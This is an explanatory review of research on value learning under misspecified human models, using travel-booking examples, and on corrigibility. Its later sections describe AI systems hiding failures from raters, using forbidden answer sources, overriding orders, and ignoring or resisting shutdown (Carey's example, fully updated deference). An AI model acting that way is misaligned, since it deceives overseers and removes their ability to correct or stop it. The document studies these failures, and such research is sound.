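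Using this measure, Skalse and Abate show that the Boltzmann model's error stays below a limit ε exactly when the person behaves as a Boltzmann chooser would with a reward function no further than ε from the true one. For small ε, once we remove the differences that don't matter, that reward function can differ from the true one by up to about 2ε times the true one's length. A limit of 0.05 therefore allows a difference of about a tenth. Skalse and Abate concede that it is hard to tell whether a given bias meets this condition, so they look separately at small changes in behaviour, wrong discount factors and wrong beliefs about the environment.

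### Opposite preferences with nearly the same behaviour

Suppose one traveller prefers the direct train to the faster one by 0.001 points, and another prefers the faster one by the same amount. With β = 1, the first books the direct train 50.025% of the time and the second 49.975%. The STARC distance between their reward functions is 1, the maximum, yet an error of 0.05 percentage points in the predicted booking rate is enough to mistake one traveller for the other.

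The same thing happens with every continuous human model, where a tiny change in the reward function makes only a tiny change in behaviour. Some pair of opposite preferences always leads to almost identical policies. So for any limit below 1 on the distance, no continuous model can guarantee that a small enough change in behaviour keeps the learner within that limit. Limited data causes the same problem even if the model is correct. The assistant would need to see about four million bookings before the first traveller's deviation from an even split was as large as one standard error.

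This is a weak reason to worry about value learning. Either traveller loses just 0.001 points by booking the wrong train, a loss that is large only as a share of what is at stake.

Skalse and Abate prove that ruling out tiny reward functions by requiring a minimum or fixed length does not solve the problem, because potential shaping can make a reward function arbitrarily long without strengthening any preference. For example, adding 900 points to the leg into the hub and subtracting 1,000 from the legs out of it gives both travellers large reward functions but leaves their preferences as weak as before.

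The theorem does not cover cases where the preferences have a known minimum strength. If the assistant knows that one train is better by at least half a point, the Boltzmann formula predicts that the traveller books the better one at least 62% of the time. An error in the model would have to shift that rate by more than 12 percentage points to reverse the inferred preference. The assistant has to learn the minimum strength from something other than the bookings, but this may not be hard for choices that people plainly care about.

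### A discount factor that is slightly wrong

Suppose a person with a discount factor of 0.95 is indifferent between 10 points now and 16.7 points in ten steps. A learner that knows the value of the immediate reward but assumes a factor of 0.99 infers that the later reward is worth only 11.1 points. It would undervalue every delayed reward in the same way.

Assuming a discount factor close to the true one does not guarantee that the inferred values will be nearly right. Skalse and Abate proved this in 2024, a year after writing that close factors would presumably give similar rankings. If actions affect what happens next, a learner with a wrong discount factor cannot guarantee any bound below 0.5 on the STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards, however small the error in the factor. The theorem covers all three standard human models and any other model whose predictions do not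 change under potential shaping.

Skalse and Abate explain it with three situations, which could be home, the hub and the coast. Suppose two travellers, Ana and Ben, both have a discount factor of 0.95. Ben's reward function is the same as Ana's, except that he gets 950 points more for the leg into the hub and 1,000 points less for the leg from the hub to the coast. Because the second leg is discounted, the changes cancel (0.95 × 1,000 = 950), and Ana and Ben behave identically. With a discount factor of 0.96, the changes don't cancel, and the route through the hub is worth 10 points less under Ben's reward function than under Ana's. If that route is worth 5 points more than the direct route under Ana's reward function, it is worth 5 points less than the direct route under Ben's.

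A learner that assumes 0.96 sees the same behaviour from both people and draws the same conclusion about them, so it must be wrong about at least one. In the extreme case, the two have opposite rankings, at a distance of 1, so any single answer is at least 0.5 from one of them. Judging the answer by the travellers' own factor of 0.95 doesn't help, because many reward functions that are equivalent at 0.96 fit the behaviour equally well, and some of them are not equivalent at 0.95.

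A smaller error does the same damage only if the rewards are larger. If the learner assumes 0.951, Ben's reward would have to be 9,500 points higher on the first leg and 10,000 lower on the second. Few people like the first half of a journey and dislike the second half that strongly. If every leg had to be worth between −10 and 10 points, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor could shift the comparison by at most 0.2 points. That would be a small loss in points, though it could still be a large share of what is at stake for a traveller who barely cares.

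Engineers can't easily avoid getting the discount factor wrong. Skalse and Abate point out that estimates of how fast people discount the future vary widely, and that reinforcement learning researchers usually pick the factor somewhat arbitrarily. People also don't discount at a constant rate, and it is still unknown whether models that allow for a varying rate have the same weakness.

### Wrong beliefs about what will happen

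An environment's dynamics are the probabilities of what follows each action. Skalse and Abate prove the same negative result for a learner that assumes different dynamics from those the person's choices are based on, even if the difference is tiny and affects only one action in one situation. They find this less surprising than the result about discounting. It is also more worrying, because the error can cause harm even when the person's preferences are ordinary.

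Suppose two travellers can take a direct train worth 5 points or a route with a connection, and both believe the connection works nine times in ten. The first gets 10 points if it works and 0 if it doesn't. The second gets 20 points if it works but loses 90 if it doesn't, perhaps because the connecting train is the last of the night.

| | Average value at a 90% chance | Average value at an 80% chance |
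|---|---|---|
| First traveller, connection | 9 | 8 |
| Second traveller, connection | 9 | −2 |
| Either traveller, direct train | 5 | 5 |

Both travellers prefer the connection by 4 points, so under the Boltzmann formula they behave identically. Suppose the connection really works only eight times in ten, and the assistant knows this but assumes the travellers know it too. It infers that both find the connection worth the risk. This inference is right for the first traveller, but the second loses 7 points on average each time the assistant books the connection.

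The inferred preferences can even be the opposite of the real ones. In an example from Skalse and Abate, someone walks on a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to go straight, diagonally up or diagonally down. One reward function gives a point for any move to the right. Another takes off a point for a straight move to the right but gives two points for a diagonal one. Both average one point per step to the right on the slippery grid. But if the learner assumes that steps always go straight, the first reward function favors stepping right and the second favors avoiding it.

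### When the mistakes cancel

The theorems compare the learned and true reward functions under the same discount factor and dynamics. But an AI that learned with the wrong discount factor would probably also plan with it, and then the two mistakes can cancel. The learner picked a reward function that reproduces the person's behaviour at a discount factor of 0.96. With that reward function and discount factor, the best action in each situation is therefore the one the person takes most often, which for a Boltzmann chooser really is the best action. An assistant that learned from Ana or Ben in this way would make the right choice for either, as long as it stayed in the same environment.

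A mistake about the dynamics cancels in the same way if the learner is wrong and the person is right. If the person is wrong, as the two travellers were about the connection, the AI repeats their mistake.

This is somewhat reassuring for an assistant that handles the same trips repeatedly. Apprenticeship learning, an older approach, has a similarly modest aim. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* describes the task as finding a reward function that is useful for matching a person's behaviour, whether or not it is the person's own.

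But an AI that only has to repeat people's usual choices could copy them without inferring any values. The main reason to learn a reward function is to use it somewhere new, where even a correct human model doesn't guarantee that the learned function will be accurate. Skalse and Abate prove that if the dynamics or the discount factor change at all after learning, then for every true reward function there is another that fits the observed behaviour equally well but differs greatly from the true one in the new setting. Watching the person in several different environments, as Cao and colleagues suggest, can remove this ambiguity, but the learner has to know what the person believes about each environment.

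### How much the worst cases matter

A guarantee that must hold for every conceivable person is easy to break, so Skalse and Abate test whether reasonable assumptions would restore it. For small changes in behaviour, the counterexamples involve people who are almost indifferent. When the model has the wrong discount factor or dynamics, every true reward function has a very different alternative that leads to the same behaviour. Knowing more about the person therefore helps only if the learner uses that knowledge to rule out these alternatives.

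A sensible rule for choosing among reward functions that fit equally well, such as preferring the simplest, is also not enough. If two people with very different values behave identically, the learner will infer the same values for both, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

Limiting the learner to a smaller set of reward functions can help if the true one is in the set. The limits on the size of each leg's reward had this effect in the hub example. Other restrictions help less than they seem to. Many researchers let rewards depend only on the situation and the action, not on the outcome. This rules out redistribution alone, which requires rewards that vary with the outcome, but Skalse and Abate note that redistribution combined with shaping is still possible. In the connection example, the second traveller's dread of missing the last train could become a penalty for anything they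 do while stranded, balanced by extra reward for choosing the route. A traveller with those rewards would still behave like the first one as long as both believed in the 90% chance.

The guarantees can also be probabilistic. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the person's reward function belongs to some set of plausible ones, such as simple functions or functions that reward only a few events. If the learner always picks from that set when it can, any guarantee that holds within the set holds for the person with at least 95% probability. Skalse and Abate leave open which sets are both narrow enough to give a useful guarantee and broad enough to contain what people want. This seems the most important gap in their work, because the answer determines how much the negative theorems matter in practice.

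The results also depend on the choice of STARC, and a different measure could make them look worse. EPIC, an earlier and more widely used distance between reward functions, counts two reward functions as different even if they differ only by redistribution. Since redistribution doesn't affect behaviour under any of the standard models, all of them would fail by that measure even if they were correct. STARC considers every pair of policies, including pairs that no sensible AI would ever have to choose between. Skalse and Abate accept that it is demanding and that a weaker measure might allow weaker but still useful guarantees.

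Later work has mostly looked for assumptions under which the inference is safe. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* confirms that a wrong temperature only rescales the reward function, provided that the rescaled function is not too large for the learner to consider. Its wider guarantee requires that the same reward function explain the person's mistakes in every environment. The second traveller, who is wrong about the connection, may not meet this condition. If the risk of missing connections differs from place to place, and the traveller misjudges it by a different amount in each, there may be no single reward function near the true one that explains all their choices. The guarantee also doesn't cover people who never choose at random, because the randomness reveals how strong their preferences are.

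Engineers can also try to measure the parameters whose errors distort the inferred values. *Supervised Reward Inference* describes earlier work that used people's behaviour in tasks with known rewards to estimate their temperature or their beliefs about the dynamics. For example, an experimenter could pay the two travellers a fixed sum for arriving early and see which connections they risk. Their choices would show how reliable they think the connections are, so the assistant would no longer have to assume that they know the true figure. The paper's own method trains a system to map behaviour directly to rewards, without an explicit human model. With either approach, engineers must assume that people behave in the tasks with known rewards as they do when pursuing their own goals.

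## Common wrong assumptions about people and the damage each does

The negative theorems show what could go wrong when learning from some conceivable person. Other studies measure how a particular mistake that engineers are likely to make affects the inferred values. Some of these mistakes are nearly harmless, while others lead the learner to conclude the opposite of the truth.

### Options the person never considered

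A shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) uses this example to study errors about the choice set, the options from which the person picked.

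The choice set matters because the Boltzmann formula compares the chosen option with every other option in the set. Suppose a traveller who dislikes changing trains sees only two itineraries, one with three changes and one with four, and books the one with three. The assistant starts with equal odds on "dislikes changes", where each change subtracts 1 point, and "likes changes", where each change adds 1 point. With β = 1, its conclusion depends on which itineraries it assumes the traveller saw.

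| Itineraries the assistant thinks the traveller saw | Odds after the booking |
|---|---|
| 3 and 4 changes (correct) | 2.7 to 1 for "dislikes changes" |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 changes | 7.4 to 1 for "likes changes" |
| 0, 1, 2 and 3 changes | 20 to 1 for "likes changes" |

The inference is worst when the traveller's booking is the least attractive of the itineraries the assistant assumes they saw, because the traveller then seems to have changed trains on purpose. If the traveller had seen and booked a direct train, no mistake about the other itineraries could have made the assistant more inclined to conclude that they like changes.

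Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern with simulated people who demonstrated routes across four grids. The grids had patches of lava, and reaching the goal was worth 2 points. Each person gave the best demonstration in their own choice set, but the robot interpreted it using a different set. Regret is how much worse the robot did than one that knew the correct set, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

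| Could the person have given the best demonstration? | The robot's choice set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options the person didn't have | 0.23 |
| No | Does both | 2.06 |

The median regret was 0 in every row, so most of these mistakes did not change what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few very bad runs. The worst had a regret of 24.7, more than twelve times the value of the goal, and accounts for half of the average over 24 runs.

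The figures in the top two rows cancel exactly. If a person would give the same demonstration from either of two choice sets, swapping the person's set with the robot's turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that if both arrangements are equally likely, the expected regret is zero. But people don't overlook options at random. In a fifth grid, the simulated person took "goal" to mean the end of the route and never considered a route that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere. The robot assumed the person had rejected that route, and its regret was 0.67.

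Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a large choice set, which makes the disasters in the last row less likely. If the set is too small, the robot may notice the error, because the person may do something outside it. But a large set doesn't fully solve the problem. In the peanut example, the robot's set contained everything the shopper had noticed, but the robot learned the opposite of the truth because the shopper had noticed only one pack.

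### A bias can reveal more than perfect choice

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a biased person is often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one if the learner knows the bias, although people might expect the opposite. They simulated eight kinds of imperfect planner, including noisy, overoptimistic and short-sighted ones. In small random environments, seven of the eight revealed more about their rewards than a perfect planner did, at least at some strength of the bias.

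A driving simulation shows why a short-sighted driver can reveal more about their goals than a far-sighted one. The driver has to merge into traffic, and the learner considers four equally likely reward functions, which differ in how much the driver cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the same two cars under all four, so the learner finds out almost nothing. A driver who plans only three steps ahead also merges there if speed matters little, but goes off the road to overtake if it matters a lot. The learner's average log loss was 0.69 after watching the short-sighted driver, equivalent to guessing between two reward functions, and 1.38 after watching the far-sighted one, equivalent to guessing among all four.

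The advantage disappears if the learner assumes the wrong bias. Suppose a traveller can take a bus worth 3 points or go to a hub and continue on a scenic train worth 6. The traveller looks only one leg ahead, sees no value in the hub and takes the bus. The assistant starts with even odds on whether the scenic train is worth 6 points or 0 to the traveller. With a correct model of the traveller, it would keep those odds, because the traveller never considered the train. With a Boltzmann model with β = 1, it interprets the bus trip as a rejection of the train and lowers the probability of the true value from 50% to 5%, a worse estimate than if it had ignored the trip.

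Chan and colleagues also found in simulations that a learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality did far worse than one that modelled people's biases correctly, and could do worse than one that didn't learn from their behaviour at all.

A rough model of the bias was often enough to avoid most of this damage. In many cases, a learner that knew the kind of bias but not its strength did much better than one using the Boltzmann model. The learner also did better when the person looked a fixed number of steps ahead and it wrongly assumed that they discounted the future steeply. These results are consistent with the theorem that a slightly wrong discount factor can ruin the inference, because the theorem concerns the worst possible reward function. Each simulated person had a single bias that never changed, which made the inference easier.

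### Acting and teaching

Chan and colleagues suggest that people could be trained to demonstrate tasks short-sightedly, because a robot would learn more from those demonstrations. People who know that a learner is watching may already change their behaviour to help it learn. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens if a robot is wrong about whether someone is teaching.

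In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person who is simply going somewhere uses either surface equally often, while a person who is teaching always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is allowed, then sees someone on the pavement. If it takes the behaviour literally, it assigns a probability of two thirds to the grass being forbidden. If it assumes that the person is teaching, it becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, which is unjustified if the person was only going somewhere.

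Milli and Dragan prove that, on any task, a robot that takes a teacher's behaviour literally does at least as well as one that reads lessons into the behaviour of someone who isn't teaching. A teacher chooses demonstrations to suit a literal robot, so that robot does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who isn't teaching. With someone who isn't teaching, the literal robot does at least as well as one that expects lessons, because its assumption is correct.

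They then used data from 60 people who had crossed a grid with coloured tiles, some of which cost points. Some participants earned points only for their own route, while the others also earned points for how well another person did after watching them. The robot had to infer from each route which of the three colours cost points. As the theorem predicts, the robot did worse when it expected lessons from people who weren't teaching than when it took teachers literally. More surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better than the one expecting lessons even with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant.

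The teaching model was a good one by the standards of cognitive science, and in simulations where people followed it exactly, the robot that used it was more accurate than the literal robot. But the teaching model described only 70% of real teachers better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that used the teaching model fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result with real teachers, because at 90% the first robot would still have been ahead. Real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

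Giving the robot a model that predicted the teachers better did not help. Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen with an example, adapted here to travel. Of three price-first travellers, two book a coach and one books a slow train. Of six comfort-first travellers, two book a slow train and four book first-class seats. Model A has these frequencies exactly right, while model B wrongly predicts that comfort-first travellers usually book the slow train. The nine bookings are four times as probable under model A as under model B, but this advantage comes entirely from the first-class seats, which both models attribute to comfort-first travellers. Only a slow-train booking is ambiguous. If the learner starts with even odds, they stay even under model A but become two to one for "comfort first" under model B, which matches the data. Model B's mistake cancels the learner's mistake of assuming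 equal numbers of both kinds of traveller, when there were twice as many comfort-first travellers.

### Raters who see only part of the work

People who rate a language model's work often see only the result. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse a rater who follows the Boltzmann formula but has to guess what the model did based on what is visible. The standard method assumes that the rater saw everything, so it learns a score for how good the work looks.

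In one example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a programming toolkit, either normally or with a command that suppresses error messages. The rater sees only a log. A successful installation is worth 11 points either way, and stopping after the driver is worth 1. A failed installation is worth −4 if the log shows the error and −5 if the error is hidden.

If the log mentions only the driver, the rater can't tell whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failure. Let p be the probability that the rater gives to a hidden failure. The silent log then looks worth

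(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−5) = 1 − 6p

This is better than the −4 for a visible failure whenever p is below 5/6. Even a rater who thinks four out of five silent logs come from hidden failures teaches the assistant to hide its errors. If the penalty for hiding a failure is r points instead of 1, the threshold is 5/(5 + r), so raters who object more strongly to concealment can prevent it with less suspicion.

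A rater's suspicion causes a different problem. When the assistant installs NumPy, a Python package, a successful installation normally prints no message. A rater who doubts that silence means success teaches the assistant to print a long log that the user doesn't want. But if the rater is too trusting, the assistant learns to skip the installation, since the log looks the same whether or not the package was installed.

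Training an AI on human ratings can fail when raters don't see everything that happens. Lang and colleagues prove that if no policy is both the best and the best-looking to raters, the trained AI does at least one of two things. It makes raters overestimate its work more than the best policy would (deceptive inflation), or it sacrifices real value so that they underestimate its work less (overjustification). The proof assumes unlimited ratings and that the same events always look the same to the rater. Missing information alone doesn't cause these failures. If raters knew the AI's policy and reasoned perfectly about it, their ratings would be right on average even if they saw nothing. Modelling what raters believe may help, though it isn't always enough to determine what they want.

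Experiments with language models show the first kind of failure. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of answers with the top rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the same training increased unverified claims, weasel words, empty rhetoric and true but misleading statements. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded three small models only for visible results. The models' use of a forbidden source of answers rose from under 1% of questions to nearly all of them.

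The danger remains even if raters are always right during training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if an evaluator makes no mistakes on the training cases but would make some elsewhere, training may produce a system that predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of a system that answers honestly. The two behave identically in training, so the ratings don't favor the honest system.

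### One score for many people

Ratings usually come from many people, and developers fit one score to all of them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a rating but is missing from the learner's data, such as the rater's income, mood or instructions.

The main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point from the distraction, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Showing the information is worth 3.2 points on average, but four out of five users vote against it. The Bradley–Terry model therefore scores showing the information 1.4 points lower than leaving it out, so the chatbot stops mentioning the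 grant.

Fitting the score better would not solve this. If low-income students gained only 2 points, everyone would still vote as before, but showing the information would now be worth −0.4 points on average. The votes therefore cannot establish whether the information should be shown. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the average value from comparisons alone.

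They also prove that if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the standard method instead ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by their average win rate against the others. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each of the others 60% of the time. Answer B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, an average of 70%, so B gets the highest score even though most raters prefer A. The majority could make A win by pretending to like B least, which would reduce B's average to 40%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) draws the same lessons for language models, including that raters who understand the rule can manipulate it.

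Pooling is generally harmless when hidden context adds random variation that is independent and equally spread for every answer, as ordinary moods might. The learned ranking then generally matches the average values. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition because the variation is concentrated in one answer and strongly lopsided.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect on a public dataset in which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They measured how often a learned score ranked a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The rate was 3.7% for a score fitted to the harmlessness ratings, 52.4% for one fitted to the helpfulness ratings, and 25.1% for one fitted to both. They also trained a model that gives each answer a range of scores. Judging answers by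 the low end of the range instead of the average cut the model's rate from 32.1% to 13.4%, and it remained equally good at identifying helpful answers.

According to Liu and colleagues, the standard model still assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism, although newer versions give each rater their own reliability or even their own reward function. Research summarised in *Hidden Consensus* (2026) found that the mix of raters and how developers handle disagreement can change how the trained model behaves. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that the right way to handle disagreement depends on why developers consult raters. Discarding outliers as noise is a mistake if the aim is to respect what different groups want.

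Some disagreement between raters is noise, but noise can still skew ratings in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found one rater who had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In a dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and higher scores may be arithmetic, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve the trained model.

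### Errors of the same size in opposite directions

Suppose a traveller prefers the direct train by 0.5 points, and a flaw in the assistant's model of the traveller shifts its estimate of that preference by 0.8 points. If the shift is upwards, the assistant estimates 1.3 points and still books the direct train, but if it is downwards, the assistant estimates −0.3 and books the wrong train.

The average size of an error is a poor guide to the damage it does. Oversights unrelated to an option's quality tend to cancel out. But a shopper who always overlooks products in dull packaging makes the same misleading choice on every visit, and each visit makes the robot more confident in the wrong conclusion.

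When engineers know which of two wrong assumptions does more damage, they can risk making the other. They can assume that people had more options rather than fewer, and take behaviour literally when they don't know whether someone is teaching. Neither direction is safe when raters see only part of the work, because trusting raters reward an AI for hiding its failures and suspicious raters reward it for proving its successes to the user's detriment.

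## Whether an AI with a wrong human model accepts correction

An AI that has inferred the wrong values does much less harm if people can still stop it. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. An AI that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to let the person decide, so value learning may make an AI corrigible without extra effort. But the strength of that reason depends on the AI's model of the person, which may be wrong.

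### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses an AI that wants to do what is best for a person but doesn't know how much the person would value a particular action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either approves the action or switches the AI off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the booking assistant is considering a non-refundable ticket that is worth +1 to the traveller with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Buying it outright is worth 0.2 on average. A traveller who never errs would approve the ticket only if it was good, so asking first is worth 0.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational person's decision is never worse than acting, and is strictly better if the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad. The AI benefits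 from waiting because the person's decision depends on the action's value, so it would have no such reason to preserve an off switch that was triggered at random.

If the traveller decides wrongly with probability e, asking is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 0.6 − e

The assistant therefore asks only if it believes e is below 0.4. If it believes e is 0.45, it values asking at 0.15 and buys the ticket without asking. If the traveller's real error rate is 0.1, asking would have been worth 0.5, so the assistant loses 0.3 points on average by not asking.

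More generally, if the assistant thinks the ticket is good with probability p, where p is above one half, it asks only if e is below 1 − p, meaning it considers the person less likely to be wrong than itself. At 99% confidence, it would override anyone it expected to err more than 1% of the time. A misspecified learner can become far more than 99% confident in a wrong hypothesis, so it may stop deferring when it most needs correction.

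Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a Boltzmann-like model of the person's errors and find the same trade-off between the AI's uncertainty and the person's reliability. Sometimes the AI is right to override the person. In their example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Designers cannot simply make the AI as uncertain as possible, because an AI that is less certain than its evidence justifies is less useful.

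The benefit of asking can be very small. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an assistant that thinks a hotel could be worth anything from −10 to 90 points to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking is worth 40 points on average and asking is worth 40.5. If the assistant misheard the answer 2% of the time, asking would be worth only 39.7, so it would book without asking. Neth adds that the theorem assumes the AI values information, and some agents designed to be especially cautious about bad outcomes don't always value it.

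An AI may also have reason not to defer to a person who is perfectly rational but lacks information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a person wants an AI to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the AI knows which system the deletion code was written for. Old code fails harmlessly on the new system and scores −1 point, but new code crashes the old system and scores −5. Code that matches earns 3 points on the old system and 5 on the new. If the AI always asks before running the code, the pair can average at most 1 point. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, they average 1.75. In some of the paper's games, giving the person more information makes the AI defer less.

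### Obeying orders or acting on inferred values

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and can either follow it or do something else. The person chooses orders according to the Boltzmann formula, so some orders are mistakes, and a blindly obedient robot carries them out. If the robot has a correct model of the person, its best policy is to infer the person's values from the orders and act on that estimate. A robot that does this never does worse on average than the obedient robot, and does better unless the person is perfectly rational. In the long run, it follows an order only if no other action would be better.

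Some errors in the model don't change this. A robot that uses maximum likelihood makes the same choices even with the wrong β, because the error only rescales the values it infers. A Bayesian robot can choose wrongly because of the same error, since β determines how much weight it gives the orders relative to its prior.

Leaving out something the person cares about does more damage. Suppose a traveller orders a train that is slower and more expensive than another because it is less crowded. If the assistant assumes that travellers only want to save time and money, none of the values it considers would make that order the best choice. It would override the order even if it were the traveller's first. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots that lacked some of the relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features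 obeyed more than robots with the correct features, and eventually performed just as well. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

They also suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether its model can account for them. If it can't, the robot should go on obeying. This catches missing features, but *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that it misses other errors. Suppose the robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. It will predict every order perfectly during the trial, then always choose the bad action afterward.

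### When an order to stop looks like a slip

The CIRL in Carey's title stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an early name for assistance games. In an assistance game, a person and an AI share a goal that only the person knows at the start. Carey asks what happens if a programming error gives the AI the wrong set of possible goals.

In the main example, the AI can take a safe action worth 1 point or a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 2 points or −50. The person knows which. There is also a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error, which would make the AI value the bad outcome at +54. An AI with this error prefers the gamble whichever outcome it expects, so nothing it could learn from the person would change its choice. If the person tells it to shut down, it carries on, because none of its hypotheses makes shutting down the best choice and it can explain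 the instruction only as a mistake by the person.

The sign error and the bad gamble occur together 5% of the time, which lowers the average score by 2.5 points. No orders the person gives can make up for this loss, because the other 95% of cases add at most 1.9 points. The guarantee from the off-switch game doesn't apply, because it assumes the AI's beliefs about the person's values are correct given the evidence. Carey notes that a wrong prior or discount factor could cause similar failures.

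Programming the AI to obey every shutdown instruction helps, because the person can order the safe action and shut the AI down if it disobeys, which earns an average of 0.9 points. But the faulty AI will avoid the situation in which the shutdown button works if it can. Offering it a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it has no fault. Carey also tries compensating it for exactly what it expects to lose by shutting down. This works if avoiding the button carries a small penalty, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial benefit.

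Carey chose the numbers so that a rare error would be disastrous, so the examples are weak evidence of how often deference would fail in practice. But they show a weakness in relying on value learning for safety. People need an off switch mainly when something else has gone wrong, and the AI is only guaranteed to have an incentive to respect it when its prior and reward model are right.

### Fully updated deference

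In the off-switch game, the AI can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an AI with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. An assistant that could find out whether the ticket is good by reading the traveller's messages would earn 0.6 points without asking, which is more than it could get by deferring to a traveller who sometimes errs.

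The essay *updated deference* develops this into a general objection, which Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates with an AI that makes office supplies. The AI thinks that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips and someone runs for the off switch, it infers that blue paperclips are wrong, but it has only an even chance of guessing which of the other two is right. If it expects people to achieve more than half of what is possible without it, being switched off is better than guessing. But it would do better still to stay on, find out which of the two people want and make that. If the AI can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

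If the AI would end up with the right values, this would not matter much, since people would have little reason to stop it. The objection matters when no amount of evidence would lead the AI to the right values. People want none of the three products, but the AI will still become certain that they want one of them. It will then resist correction just as an AI given a fixed wrong goal from the start would. Its uncertainty only delays the conflict, and a sufficiently capable AI might resist even before it becomes certain.

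Making the AI believe that it can learn nothing more by observing people would remove its reason to defer to them, because it would also have to believe that their decisions reveal nothing about the right goal. According to *updated deference*, the AI would keep deferring only if it expected its own conclusions to be wrong even after it had considered all the evidence, including people's attempts to stop it. The essay leaves open how to build such an AI.

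The argument is strongest for an AI that can predict what it will learn and can learn it without people's help. An assistant that has to learn slowly from the traveller's answers still has a reason to ask, at least while it is uncertain.

### Broader priors

Stuart Russell, whose research group at Berkeley works on assistance games, replied to the objection in an exchange published by Astral Codex Ten. He maintained that the AI would let itself be switched off, because it should start from a weak prior, which commits it to very little, and converge gradually. He also compared a method for learning values to an algorithm for finding square roots, which is real progress over guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Eliezer Yudkowsky, arguing MIRI's side, agreed that such a method is almost certainly much simpler than human values themselves, but denied that anyone has one that works. He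 thought a perfect method would remove the need to stop the AI, but that an AI built with an imperfect method would still refuse to be stopped.

A broad prior helps if it includes the truth. Otherwise, the extra breadth may delay the AI's overconfidence but doesn't restore the guarantee. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that an AI must represent its uncertainty about a person's values to stay under the supervision of someone whose reasoning is limited. Representing that uncertainty doesn't guarantee that the AI will stay under supervision.

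Carey doubted that an AI could reason about every possible set of values, and until recently researchers had solved only assistance games with around ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than 10^400 possible goals, in which it helps a player build a house in *Minecraft* without seeing the plan. They trained it with a human model that combined planning with imitation of five recorded players. This model predicted real players' actions with a log loss of about 2, while a model approximating Boltzmann rationality predicted them very badly, with a log loss of 12.2.

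The assistant accepted corrections from real people. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the player removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. An imperfect human model can therefore be good enough for an AI to learn from correction. However, the assistant's hypothesis class included every possible house, and the assistant had nothing to gain by stopping the player from correcting it.

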